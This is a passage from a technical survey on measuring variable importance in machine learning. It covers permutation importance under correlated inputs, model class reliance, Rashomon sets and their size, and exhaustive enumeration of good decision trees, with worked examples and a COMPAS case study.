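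In a larger simulation with ten inputs and 2,000 cases, random forests and neural networks often ranked two correlated inputs with coefficients of 1 above an uncorrelated input with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regression did not, because the true relationship was linear and the regression also predicted correctly where it had no data. Without correlation, all three methods ranked the inputs correctly. The problem therefore requires both correlated inputs and a flexible model, which are often found together in practice.

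The scores still describe the fitted model, but partly on cases it will never be used on. Hooker and Mentch recommended methods that need extra modeling, either of the outcome without the variable or of how the variable depends on the others. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou made this point in the subtitle of the published version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (2021), with the words "there is no free variable importance".

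### What each remedy measures

To see how the methods differ, suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise, both inputs have a variance of 1, and a linear regression has found the right coefficients from plenty of data. The last two columns show how much each method raises the average squared error.

| Method | Question it answers | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle x₁ among all cases | How much does this model use x₁? | 2 | 2 |
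| Shuffle x₁ among cases with the same x₂ | How much does this model use the part of x₁ that x₂ does not reveal? | 2 | 0.38 |
| Drop x₁ and refit | How much accuracy would be lost without x₁? | 1 | 0.19 |
| Drop both and refit | How much accuracy would be lost without the pair? | 2 | 3.8 |

These figures follow from formulas that Hooker and Mentch give for linear regression. Shuffling x₁ among all cases raises the error by 2b²v, where b is its coefficient and v its variance. The factor of 2 appears because the difference between the true value and an independent random draw has a variance of 2v. Shuffling only among cases with the same x₂ replaces v with the variance that remains when x₂ is known, which is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Dropping x₁ and refitting raises the error by half as much as this restricted shuffling, because the new model uses the best prediction of x₁ from x₂ instead of a random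 value.

With a correlation of 0.9, dropping either input raises the error by only 0.19, but dropping both raises it by 3.8. Variables 12 and 17 in the hepatitis data are in the same situation. An analyst who deleted every variable with a low drop-and-refit score would lose both. Hooker and Mentch recommend also removing pairs of variables together, because the scores for single variables don't measure the pair's combined importance.

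The choice of method can also matter on real data. In a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 variables, temperature ranked as important under ordinary shuffling but much lower when Hooker and Mentch shuffled it and then grew a new forest. Screening variables by the ordinary scores might have kept temperature and discarded the year, which could have harmed later analysis.

Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, showed that as the data grow, Breiman's measure approaches the sum of three quantities: the explained variance lost if the variable is removed, the variance it would account for if it were independent of the other inputs, and a remainder with no clear interpretation. The remainder is zero when the inputs are independent. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the three quantities are 0.19, 1 and 0.81, which add up to the 2 in the table.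 The proof assumes that every combination of input values can occur, so errors on impossible combinations are additional to these three quantities.

Software packages also differ in whether they measure the error of each tree or of the whole forest. One common version of the whole-forest approach leaves out the middle quantity, so it would give 1 in the example instead of 2. Bénard and colleagues found that people use these versions interchangeably, although the versions can rank variables differently.

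They distinguished two reasons for measuring importance. Someone who wants a short list of good predictors should keep only one of two surrogates, while someone looking for variables to investigate further should keep both. For a short list, they proposed estimating the loss from dropping a variable without growing a new forest, by ignoring each tree's splits on that variable and recalculating the predictions from the training cases. The analyst repeatedly removes the least useful variable and recalculates the scores, so one surrogate's score can rise after the other is removed.

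*TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for importance scores that are inflated because shuffling creates impossible cases. In simulations, it flagged correlated inputs but usually not independent ones. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) compares three ways to keep shuffled cases realistic and reports that they identify the variables behind simulated outcomes much better than ordinary shuffling. By contrast, *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that shuffling among similar cases can seriously underestimate the importance of correlated variables. When there are many correlated variables, the groups of "similar" cases must also be wide, so shuffling within them again produces unrealistic combinations. The paper instead proposes measuring importance by how predictions change when a variable moves a short distance among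 cases that already have nearby values.

The two sides partly disagree about the right answer. In the table, x₁ has a coefficient of 1 whether or not it is correlated with x₂. If importance means the size of the effect, x₁ should have the same score in both columns, and 0.38 is an underestimate. But if importance means what x₁ adds beyond x₂, the score should fall when the two are correlated.

Shuffling a variable only among similar cases cannot measure its importance when it is an exact function of other variables. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes an example from gamma-ray astronomy, a density feature defined as the logarithm of an image's brightness divided by its width times its length. Ordinary shuffling gives images a density that contradicts their other measurements. Shuffling only among images with the same brightness,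 width and length would change nothing, so the density would always score zero, even if the forest used it in every tree.

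## Importance measured across all near-optimal models, from 2018

A variable can have a high permutation importance in one model and almost none in an equally accurate one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* gives an example from the FICO credit data. Logistic regression relied most on a measure of revolving debt, but a two-layer additive model, slightly more accurate at 73.8%, hardly used it. Scrambling the number of recent credit inquiries raised the additive model's loss by 8%. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) proposed reporting the lowest and highest importance that a variable has in any good model.

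### Model reliance and model class reliance

Fisher and colleagues start with a single model f. Its model reliance on a variable X₁ is

MR(f) = (expected loss with X₁ taken from another random case)/(expected ordinary loss).

A value of 1 means the model does not rely on X₁, and a value of 2 means scrambling X₁ doubles the loss. X₁ can also be a group of variables, such as race and sex, which the analyst scrambles together. Values below 1 occur when a model reverses the direction of a variable's relationship with the outcome, but then the class usually contains a more accurate model with a reliance of exactly 1.

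The next step is to choose a model class F, a reference model f_ref and a tolerance ε. The ε-Rashomon set is

R(ε) = {f in F: expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of f_ref + ε}.

The analyst fixes the reference model in advance, because nobody knows exactly which model in the class is best, and that would be the natural reference. The reference could be a flowchart that a hospital already uses to judge how severe injuries are, or a model fitted to separate data.

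Model class reliance is the range of reliances in this set:

[MCR₋(ε), MCR₊(ε)] = [lowest MR(f), highest MR(f)] for f in R(ε).

If the top of the range is close to 1, no good model in the class relies much on the variable, and the analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the bottom is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on it.

These definitions use expected losses over the whole population, which are replaced by average losses in a sample of n cases. Breiman shuffled a variable once, but Fisher and colleagues combine every case with the value of X₁ from each of the other n − 1 cases and average all n(n − 1) losses, so the result does not depend on one random shuffle.

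### Two identical inputs

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are identical, with a variance of 1, and the outcome is Y = X₁ plus noise with a variance of 0.5. Every model of the form wX₁ + (1 − w)X₂ makes the same predictions and has a loss of 0.5. By the rule for linear regression (twice the variance times the squared coefficient), scrambling X₁ raises the loss to 0.5 + 2w². The model reliance on X₁ is therefore

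(0.5 + 2w²)/0.5 = 1 + 4w².

| Model | Loss | Reliance on X₁ | Reliance on X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| X₁ | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3X₁ − 2X₂ | 0.5 | 37 | 17 |

If the model class allows only values of w between 0 and 1, the range for X₁ is 1 to 5, even with a tolerance of zero. If w can be any number, the range has no upper limit. Limiting the size of the coefficients, as ridge regression implicitly does, makes the range finite. If the squared coefficients can sum to at most 1, w must lie between 0 and 1 and the range again ends at 5. If they can sum to at most 5, w can reach 2 and the range ends at 17. More data would not change any of these ranges, so an analyst who reports one also has to report the model class.

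### Estimating and computing the range

A range computed from a sample may be too narrow, because chance can push a good model's loss above the threshold. Fisher and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

MCR₊(ε) ≤ sample MCR₊(ε_out) + Q_out, where ε_out = ε + 2B√(ln(3/δ)/(2n)).

Here B is the largest possible difference between a good model's loss and the reference model's loss on a single case. Raising the tolerance to ε_out makes it very likely that the sample's Rashomon set includes the good model with the highest true reliance. Q_out allows for the error in measuring that model's reliance. A matching bound applies to the bottom of the range. The increase in tolerance and Q_out both shrink toward zero as the sample grows.

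Both corrections shrink slowly as the sample grows. For a classification problem with 1,000 cases and δ = 5%, the tolerance rises by 0.09, or nine percentage points of error. If the models misclassify at least 20% of the cases, Q_out adds about 1.26 to the top of the range. Fisher and colleagues call such intervals impractically large and use the theorem only to show that the sample range is a sensible estimate.

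A sample range can also be too wide, because its most extreme models may overfit the data or only appear to rely so heavily on the variable. To rule this out, Fisher and colleagues need a limit on the model class's complexity, which they measure as the number of models needed for every model in the class to be close to at least one of them. For practical intervals, they recompute the range on 500 bootstrap samples, then take the 2.5th percentile of the lower ends and the 97.5th percentile of the upper ends.

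Most classes contain infinitely many models, so a computer cannot check them one by one. To find the bottom of the range, Fisher and colleagues choose a number γ and search the class for the smallest value, h, of

(scrambled loss) + γ × (ordinary loss).

Dividing by the ordinary loss shows that every model's reliance is at least h/(ordinary loss) − γ. If h is not negative and a good model's loss is at most L, a good model's reliance is at least h/L − γ. The program uses binary search to find the γ that gives the best such bound. A similar search finds the top of the range.

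In linear regression with squared error, both losses are quadratic functions of the coefficients, so each step is a standard problem that computers can solve exactly, even with a limit on the coefficients. Kernel regression, which predicts an outcome from a case's similarity to a fixed set of reference cases, can describe curved relationships. Its predictions are still weighted sums of those similarities, so the same method works but takes more computation. Fisher and colleagues had no general solution for neural networks, for which even finding the lowest possible loss is an open problem.

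### Race and sex in the COMPAS score

COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to judge the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, so outsiders cannot scramble its inputs and see how the score changes. Fisher and colleagues instead studied models that predict the score from public records.

Fisher and colleagues used data on 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the records listed as African-American or Caucasian. The outcome was the COMPAS score for violent reoffending. They classed race and sex as "inadmissible" inputs, and age, the number of prior offenses and whether the current charge was a felony as "admissible." They used 500 defendants to set up a class of kernel regressions and fit a reference model, then used the other 2,873 to measure reliance on each group of inputs. They set the tolerance at 10% of the cross-validated squared error.

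| | Race and sex | Age, priors and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Loss after dropping the group and refitting, relative to before | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Model class reliance | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% bootstrap interval | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Some good models do not rely on race and sex, and scrambling both raises the squared error of any good model in the class by at most 56%. Every good model relies more on the admissible group than any good model relies on race and sex, though the bootstrap intervals overlap slightly. The upper limit of 3.61 for the admissible group comes from the restriction on the class's complexity, because no model in the class exceeds it, even one that predicts badly. COMPAS may therefore rely more on age and criminal record than the range suggests.

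To apply these ranges to COMPAS, Fisher and colleagues assume that the class contains at least one good model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unrecorded substitutes for them. They make the same assumption about the admissible variables. These assumptions are weaker than assuming that COMPAS itself belongs to the class, but nobody can check them without access to the COMPAS formula.

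The result is also little evidence of whether the score is fair. Relative to how often they commit crimes, people in some racial groups are arrested more than people in others, particularly for minor and drug offenses, so the number of prior offenses can partly stand in for race. A model that relies heavily on this "admissible" variable can therefore still reproduce a racial bias.

### Which reliances occur together

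Separate ranges do not show which combinations of reliances are possible. In the worked example, with w between 0 and 1, both inputs have a range of 1 to 5. Every good model needs at least one of the inputs, because w and 1 − w cannot both be zero, but the two ranges alone do not rule out a good model that needs neither.

Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, addressed this by recording how much each good model relies on each variable. Each model becomes a point with one coordinate per variable, and the points together form the cloud. In the worked example, the cloud is a curve from (1, 5) through (2, 2) to (5, 1). When there are more than two variables, they plot two at a time.

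They used this method to predict whether 7,214 defendants in Broward County would reoffend within two years, from six yes-or-no variables. No formula describes the Rashomon set for logistic regression, so they drew random coefficients near the best ones, kept those with a low enough loss, and fitted an ellipsoid around them. They then repeated the search from a slightly larger ellipsoid until the boundary stabilized. Reliance on prior offenses reached 1.13, and reliance on race reached about 1.05. Some good models did not use race. The good models that relied most on race had a reliance on prior offenses of only 1.025 to 1.075, so race tended to matter more when prior offenses mattered less. Decision trees showed a similar trade-off.

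Dong and Rudin offered this in reply to the news organization ProPublica, which had concluded from one linear model that COMPAS depends on race. Dong and Rudin were right that a single model cannot establish this dependence. But ProPublica's model predicted COMPAS scores and theirs predicted reoffending, so their experiment does not show whether ProPublica's conclusion was wrong.

A cloud can also help an analyst choose a model. In a survey about coffee shop coupons, one variable recorded whether drivers had somewhere urgent to go. Dong and Rudin considered it unreliable because a survey cannot create real urgency. They found a logistic regression that relied on this variable less than the best model did (1.06 instead of 1.10), but its loss was 3% higher. All the good models relied on whether the driver ever drank coffee, with reliance ranging from 1.19 to 1.31.

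In another experiment, they sampled 417 good logistic regressions that distinguished cats from dogs using features computed by a neural network. For four of these, they gradually altered a picture to raise the model's estimated probability that it showed a dog. The changes produced something like a dog's head above the animal's body for two of the models and an extra eye for the other two. In *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning* (2021), Ning, Ong and colleagues later built clouds from Shapley values, which measure a variable's average contribution when variables are added to the model in different orders.

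### Random forests and resampled data

Smith, Mansilla and Goulding (2020), in *Model Class Reliance for Random Forests*, extended the range to random forests. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), one referee noted that the running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the problem, and that the method did better than its competitors on artificial data with known importances. Three of the four referees recommended acceptance. The fourth objected that the paper did not compare the method with simpler alternatives, such as retraining the forest many times, and the meta-reviewer agreed.

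For small decision trees, a program can now list the whole Rashomon set and compute the range exactly. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) did this for four data sets and compared the results with ranges from random samples of 1%, 5% and 25% of the trees. The sampled ranges approached the exact ones as the samples grew. A sample may miss the most extreme models, so its range can be too narrow but never too wide. This also applies to Dong and Rudin's sampled regressions.

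Even an exact range can change considerably with the data. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 bootstrap samples from an artificial data set of 124 cases. The Rashomon set contained from ten to more than ten thousand trees, depending on the sample. They measured importance as a difference, so 0 means no importance. For one variable, the range was −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst would conclude from the first sample that the variable is unimportant in some good trees, but from the second that it is important in all of them.

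Their solution is to combine the samples:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample and find its Rashomon set.
2. Measure the variable's importance in every model in the set.
3. For each value k, record the share of these models in which the importance is at most k.
4. Repeat for many bootstrap samples and average the shares.

The result is a distribution of importance instead of a range. Each resample counts equally, however many models its Rashomon set contains. An analyst needs at least ln(2/δ)/(2t²) resamples to get within t of the share that infinitely many would give, with probability 1 − δ. When t and δ are both 0.05, that is 738 resamples. The bound covers only the number of resamples, and adding more cannot make up for having too few original cases.

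In simulations with four known data-generating processes, the method separated relevant from irrelevant variables perfectly, but so did four others, including ordinary permutation importance in a random forest. The method had a clearer advantage in estimating how important each variable was. Donnelly and colleagues computed intervals from one data set and checked them against each variable's importance under the true process in 500 new data sets. Their intervals contained the true value 95% of the time, while each competing method almost always missed it for at least one variable.

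They also looked for genes associated with high HIV activity, using 14,614 infected cells from two donors. The gene LINC00486 ranked first, with an importance above zero in 78.4% of the distribution. Model class reliance would not have singled it out, since the range included zero in 96.2% of the bootstrap samples. In nearly every sample, then, some good tree did not need the gene, so the results do not seem to support Donnelly and colleagues' description of them as strong evidence that it is "necessary for good models." Their finding that most good trees use the gene is still a sensible reason to investigate it further.

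A distribution also depends on how one counts models. In the worked example, with w spread evenly between 0 and 1, half the models have a reliance on X₁ of at most 2. If an analyst writes w as v² and spreads v evenly instead, the share is 71%, though the models are the same. Counting each tree equally avoids this choice of scale, but a variable that appears in many slightly different trees still gets more weight. The range does not depend on how models are counted, because repeating a model does not change the lowest or highest value.

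### When the explanation method causes the disagreement

Two good models can behave fairly similarly and still receive different explanations. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested this with 85 models for each of two data sets, on California house prices and red wine quality. They kept the models whose squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for house prices and 27 for wine. They then explained individual predictions with SHAP, which uses Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a case.

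With SHAP, pairs of models disagreed about the most important variable in 10% to 12% of comparisons. If such a disagreement is real, each model's predictions should respond more strongly to the variable that its explanation ranks first. This did not hold in 76% of the disagreements about house prices and 66% of those about wine. LIME rarely produced disagreement, and for wine it gave almost every model the same top variable. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations often come from the explanation method. Their evidence is limited to two fairly simple data sets, and all 16 models for house prices were boosted trees, so there may have been little real disagreement to detect.

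### The choice of tolerance

Nobody has a general rule for choosing ε, and a small change can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the two inputs in the worked example have a correlation of 0.99 instead of being identical, and Y still depends only on X₁. If the limit for a good model is 1% above the lowest loss, every good linear regression gives X₁ a coefficient of at least about 0.5 and has a reliance on it of at least about 2. If the limit is 4%, the model 0.99X₂ also qualifies, and it does not use X₁.

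Lowering the tolerance narrows the range only slowly. For linear regression with uncorrelated inputs, Dong and Rudin's formulas give a range whose width is proportional to √ε when reliance is measured as a difference in loss. If Y is a single input plus noise, with the same variances as before, scrambling the input raises the best model's loss by 2. A tolerance of 4% of the lowest loss gives a range of 1.72 to 2.28, and a tolerance of 1% gives 1.86 to 2.14.

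The right tolerance also depends on its purpose. If the aim is to find the one true model within a known family of probability distributions, statistical theory suggests a value. Fisher and colleagues describe a result for losses based on the logarithm of the probability that a model gives the data. Under standard conditions, a tolerance of about 3.84/(2n), where n is the number of cases, reproduces an ordinary large-sample 95% confidence interval for a single parameter. With 1,000 cases this is only 0.0019, and it shrinks as data accumulate. But if the aim is to know which models a user could choose with an acceptable loss of accuracy, the tolerance need not shrink. The 10% in the COMPAS study and the 15% chosen by Spieker and colleagues serve this second purpose. Spieker and colleagues chose theirs partly because the number of good house-price models stopped growing at about 10%, but this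 shows only that none of their 85 models fell just above that threshold.

A wide range is sometimes correct, as it is for two identical inputs. Fisher and colleagues also propose scrambling X₁ only among cases with the same X₂. This narrows the range, giving every model in the worked example a reliance of exactly 1, but it measures a different quantity, which is how much a model relies on information in X₁ that X₂ does not contain.

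### From good models to nature

Fisher and colleagues can learn about nature from a Rashomon set only if at least one good model in the class relies on the variable as much as the true relationship does. They tested this in simulations where the true relationship was increasingly curved but the class contained only straight-line models. With moderate curvature, bootstrap intervals for the range still included the true reliance at least 95% of the time, while intervals based on single fitted models began to fail. The intervals for the range were about two to four times as wide as the single-model intervals. With stronger curvature, both methods failed, mainly because no good straight-line model relied on the variable by the right amount. Larger samples generally made the errors worse because they narrowed the intervals around a wrong value.

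Donnelly and colleagues make the stronger assumption that if the models in the Rashomon set have nearly the same losses as the true process, their variable importances are also distributed nearly as they are for the true process. They argue that this is realistic for several model classes, including linear models. The assumption fails in the example of the two identical inputs, where every model has exactly the same losses as the true process but the reliance on X₁ varies from 1 to 5. That range still includes the true reliance, which is 5.

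Even for the true relationship, reliance on a variable depends on how much the variable varies as well as on the size of its effect. Suppose that in two towns a lift adds 100 euros to the rent of any flat, the remaining noise has a variance of 3,600, and the analyst has measured everything that affects both whether a flat has a lift and its rent. A formula by Fisher and colleagues then gives a reliance of 2.39 in a town where half the flats have lifts, but 1.5 in a town where one in ten does. The reliance is higher in the first town because knowing which flats have lifts improves the predictions more there.

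## How large Rashomon sets are and whether they contain simple models, from 2019

Model class reliance depends only on the most extreme models in a Rashomon set, not on how many models the set contains. Semenova, Rudin and Parr studied the size of the set in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (2019). They argued that if many complex models predict about equally well, there is probably a simple model that does too. Rudin later used this argument against Breiman's "Occam" lesson, that accurate models generally have to be complex.

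### Measuring the size of a set

The Rashomon volume is the size of the Rashomon set. In a finite model class, it is simply the number of models in the set. For models with adjustable coefficients, it is the length, area or volume that the good coefficients occupy. The Rashomon ratio is

(volume of the Rashomon set)/(volume of the whole model class),

or the probability that a model drawn at random from the class is a good one.

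Suppose the class contains all models of the form wx with w between −2 and 2. The input x has an average square of 1, and the best value of w is 1. Moving w by d from 1 raises the average squared error by d², so with a tolerance of 0.04 the good values run from 0.8 to 1.2. The Rashomon volume is 0.4 and the ratio is 10%. With ten uncorrelated inputs of this kind, the good coefficients form a ten-dimensional ball and the ratio is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³.

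The ratio also depends on the limits the analyst sets for the class. If w can run from −20 to 20, the ratio for one input drops from 10% to 1%, although the good models are the same. Redundant inputs, such as age in years and age in days, also distort the ratio, because many combinations of coefficients then give the same predictions. For classification, Semenova and colleagues therefore also defined a pattern Rashomon ratio, which counts models as one if they make the same predictions for every case in the data.

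### From many good models to a simple one

In one version of the argument, the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If a share r of the complex models is good, the probability that m simple models include no good one is about (1 − r)^m. With r = 1% and m = 526, this is 0.5%, so a class of 526 simple models would almost certainly contain a good one. Semenova and colleagues accept that the random sampling assumption is artificial, since nobody chooses a simple model class at random.

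Their more realistic version has three conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model within some distance δ of it. The difference in loss between two models must be at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. And the Rashomon set must be large enough to contain balls, where a ball consists of all the models within δ of a central one. Each ball then contains a simple model, and balls that don't overlap contain different ones, so there are at least as many good simple models as non-overlapping balls that fit in the set.

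In classification, the distance between two models can be the share of cases on which they disagree. If a deep tree has an error rate of 20% and a shallow tree disagrees with it on 3% of cases, the shallow tree's error rate is at most 23%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the shallow tree is in the Rashomon set. If every shallow tree disagrees with the deep one on at least 10% of cases, this argument can't show that any of them is in the set.

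Simple models can approximate complex ones well in some problems and badly in others. Semenova and colleagues cite a standard result that N constant pieces approximate a smooth function of d inputs with an error that shrinks like N^(−1/d). Halving the error takes twice as many pieces with one input but 1,024 times as many with ten, and the model is then no longer simple.

A huge number of good models does not guarantee a simple one, as an invented example shows. Suppose each case has ten independent yes-or-no inputs, with yes and no equally likely. The outcome is positive 90% of the time if the number of yeses is odd, and 10% of the time if it is even. A tree that tests all ten inputs has 1,024 endpoints and is right 90% of the time. It can test the inputs in any order, and the order can differ between branches, so there are more than 10²²⁴ such trees, all equally accurate. They also make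 the same predictions, so they would count as a single model in the pattern Rashomon ratio. But a tree that never tests more than nine inputs for a case is right only half the time, and any tree within five percentage points of the best needs almost 900 endpoints.

### Ratios on 38 data sets

Semenova and colleagues tested their idea on 38 classification data sets from a public repository, most of them with 15 to 25 variables. They ran five algorithms on each: logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. They could not measure the Rashomon set of all these model classes together, so they used decision trees with seven levels of questions as a stand-in. For each split of the data, they sampled 250,000 trees and counted those whose error rate was at most five percentage points above the lowest achieved by any of the five algorithms.

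Even the ratios described as large were only about 10⁻³⁷% or 10⁻³⁸%, while small ones were 10⁻⁴⁰% or less. They are probably this small largely because there are so many ways to assign predictions to a tree's endpoints. A full tree with seven levels has 128 endpoints, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ ways to assign one of two classes to each. If only one assignment gave an accurate tree for each set of questions, the ratio could not exceed about 3 × 10⁻³⁷%. A "large" ratio may therefore mean that a sizable share of the possible sets of questions give accurate trees once the endpoints have sensible predictions.

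Wherever the ratio was large, the five algorithms had training accuracies within about five percentage points of one another, and each algorithm's test accuracy was within about five points of its training accuracy. The random-sample version of the argument cannot explain this, because at a ratio of 10⁻³⁷%, about 5 × 10³⁹ randomly scattered simple models would be needed for a 99.5% chance of including a good one. If the theory explains the result, it must be because simple models approximate complex ones well on these data.

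The algorithms also performed alike on some data sets with small Rashomon ratios, perhaps partly because correlated inputs lower the measured ratio. On other data sets with small ratios, they performed very differently. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard algorithms first and looking for an interpretable model if they all do about equally well. This is sensible because fitting standard models takes much less computation than searching for the best simple one, but similar scores do not prove that the Rashomon set is large.

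The tolerance of five percentage points is also generous. If the best model has an error rate of 5%, a model that makes twice as many mistakes still counts as good.

Semenova and colleagues also plotted the lowest training error against the Rashomon ratio as the model class grew, for these 38 data sets and 14 regression data sets. All 52 plots showed all or part of the same pattern, in which the error first fell while the ratio stayed about the same or rose, and then the ratio fell while the error hardly changed. They recommend choosing a class near the turning point, where a larger class would add many bad models but little accuracy.

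### Why noise may enlarge the set

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, proposed a reason why large ratios are common. By noise they mean randomness in the outcomes. Whether someone commits another crime within two years, for example, may depend on whether that person finds a job. Their account has four steps:

1. Noise makes the loss more variable. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases, its loss of 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Flipping 20% of the outcomes at random raises the error rate to 26% and the variance to 0.19.
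2. A more variable loss makes the training error a less reliable guide to the error on new cases.
3. The analyst notices this through cross-validation and switches to a simpler model class.
4. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler class, and some of them may be simpler still.

For the second step, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the true Rashomon set satisfies

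true error − training error ≤ (2/(3n))·ln(M/δ) + √((2σ²/n)·ln(M/δ)),

where n is the number of cases, M the number of good models and σ² the largest variance of the loss among them. With 1,000 cases, a million good models and δ = 5%, the extra noise in the example raises this limit from 6.6 to 9.2 percentage points. A higher limit does not prove that the actual gap grows. But on four real data sets the gap did grow as the researchers added noise, and cross-validation chose shallower CART trees.

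The limit also shrinks as the number of cases grows. With a million cases instead of 1,000, the 9.2 points fall to about 0.3, so noise alone is a much weaker reason to choose a simpler class.

The fourth step holds because the total number of models grows faster with complexity than the number of good ones. In experiments on 19 data sets, the ratio of good models to all models fell as trees got deeper or linear models used more variables. The researchers also prove the result for trees under two assumptions. The first is that the data contain enough uninformative variables, and that no tree built only from these variables is good. The second is that correct predictions outnumber errors at every endpoint of every good tree by at least the tolerance times the total number of cases.

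They consider both assumptions typical in practice, but the one about endpoints is hard to meet when the data are noisy. A full tree with four levels has 16 endpoints. With a tolerance of 5%, the share of correct predictions must exceed the share of errors by at least 80 percentage points, so the error rate can be at most 10%. With a tolerance of 1%, it can be as high as 42%.

Noise can also enlarge the set when the model class stays the same. On 12 data sets, the researchers flipped up to 25% of the outcomes, repeating this 25 times at each noise level. Each time, they listed all the good trees with up to four levels. The average number of good trees rose with the noise. The trees' predictions also tended to differ more, except on two data sets that may already have been very noisy.

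Noise does not enlarge the Rashomon set in every model class. Semenova and colleagues showed in 2019 that, in linear regression with a fixed tolerance, the Rashomon volume depends only on the inputs, so outcomes of pure noise give the same volume as outcomes on an exact line. The 2023 paper proves that noise in the inputs raises the Rashomon ratio in ridge regression, but this is because such noise acts like a stronger penalty and so shrinks the model class. If the tolerance is a percentage of the lowest loss, noise in the outcomes does enlarge the set, but only because it raises the lowest loss and therefore the tolerance. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

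### Listing every good tree

Samples can show that good simple models exist, but they can miss most of them. TreeFARMS, the program described in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, instead finds every good tree of limited size. It works with yes-or-no variables and gives each tree the score

error rate on the training cases + λ × number of endpoints.

An existing program first finds the tree with the lowest score by considering the whole tree instead of choosing one question at a time, as CART does. If this tree has five endpoints and an error rate of 20%, and λ is 0.01, its score is 0.25. With a tolerance of 10%, TreeFARMS must then find every tree with a score up to 0.275.

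With 20 yes-or-no variables and at most four levels, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees, far too many to check individually. TreeFARMS therefore builds trees in stages and uses lower bounds on their scores to discard unfinished ones. Suppose an unfinished tree has four endpoints, and the ones that are already final misclassify 24% of all cases. Even if the rest of the tree made no mistakes, the tree's score would be at least 0.24 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.28. This is above the limit, so the program drops the tree and every tree that extends it.

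Another bound uses cases with identical inputs. If 30 flats have the same inputs and 10 of them are expensive, every tree misclassifies at least 10 of the 30. For the unfinished part of the tree, the program adds these unavoidable errors to the bound. Each extra endpoint also adds λ to the score, so the program checks whether the bound plus λ is above the limit. If it is, no further split can produce a good tree. None of these rules can discard a tree that belongs in the set.

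The other difficulty is storing the results. With 1,000 training cases, the number of errors can take only 1,001 values, so many trees and branches have the same score. TreeFARMS stores those with equal scores together and reuses a branch wherever it fits, instead of writing out every tree in full.

On one small benchmark, Monk2, it found about 10⁸ good trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a Bayesian sampling program found 488 distinct trees, and other methods, including random forests and CART on resampled data, found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these methods were not in the Rashomon set. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, with λ = 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%, there were about 10¹² good trees. These counts overstate the variety, since trees that make the same splits in a different order can make identical predictions.

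The complete set also helps with the instability that Breiman saw when he removed 2–3% of the training cases. The best tree after removing a share k of the cases is certain to be in the original Rashomon set if the tolerance is at least 2k divided by the original best score. With a best score of 0.25, a tolerance of 20% covers the removal of any 2.5% of the cases. The guarantee applies only to the tree with the lowest score, which may differ from the tree that CART would grow.

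TreeFARMS often runs out of memory when there are many variables. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents an exact method that produces trees from best to worst, so the user can stop after a chosen number. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, give up the guarantee of finding every tree to gain speed. For each possible question, their program quickly builds one good tree on each side and skips the question if the combined score is above the limit. These quick trees may not be the best, so the program can skip a question that would have led to a tree within the limit.

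The table compares running times for trees with up to five levels, λ = 0.02 and a tolerance of 3%. A dash means the method did not finish within 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory.

| Data set | Cases | Yes-or-no variables | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 9 minutes | 11 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
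| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | – | 18 hours | 26 seconds |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | – | 34 hours | 35 seconds |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | – | – | 40 minutes |

On the 22 data sets where Heile and colleagues had a complete list of the good trees for comparison, PRAXIS found at least 98% of them on average. No complete list exists for the Higgs data, so nobody knows how many good trees PRAXIS missed there.

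### Additive models and neural networks

A generalized additive model adds up a separate curve for each variable, and people can inspect the curves one at a time. Its weights can take any value, so the good models can't all be listed. But the good weights lie in a region around the best ones, much like the ball in the ten-input regression, and a 2023 method by Chudi Zhong and colleagues approximates the set by sampling around such a region. For scoring systems, which add up a few whole-number points, *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* recommends the program FasterRisk. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes similar work on sets of if-then rules, including a 2025 method that maps the trade-offs between accuracy, sparsity and stability.

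With a collection of good models, users can look for one that meets requirements not included in the loss function. For instance, they can drop every tree in which a longer criminal record lowers the predicted risk. The interactive tool TimberTrek supports this search by displaying the 1,365 best trees for the COMPAS data.
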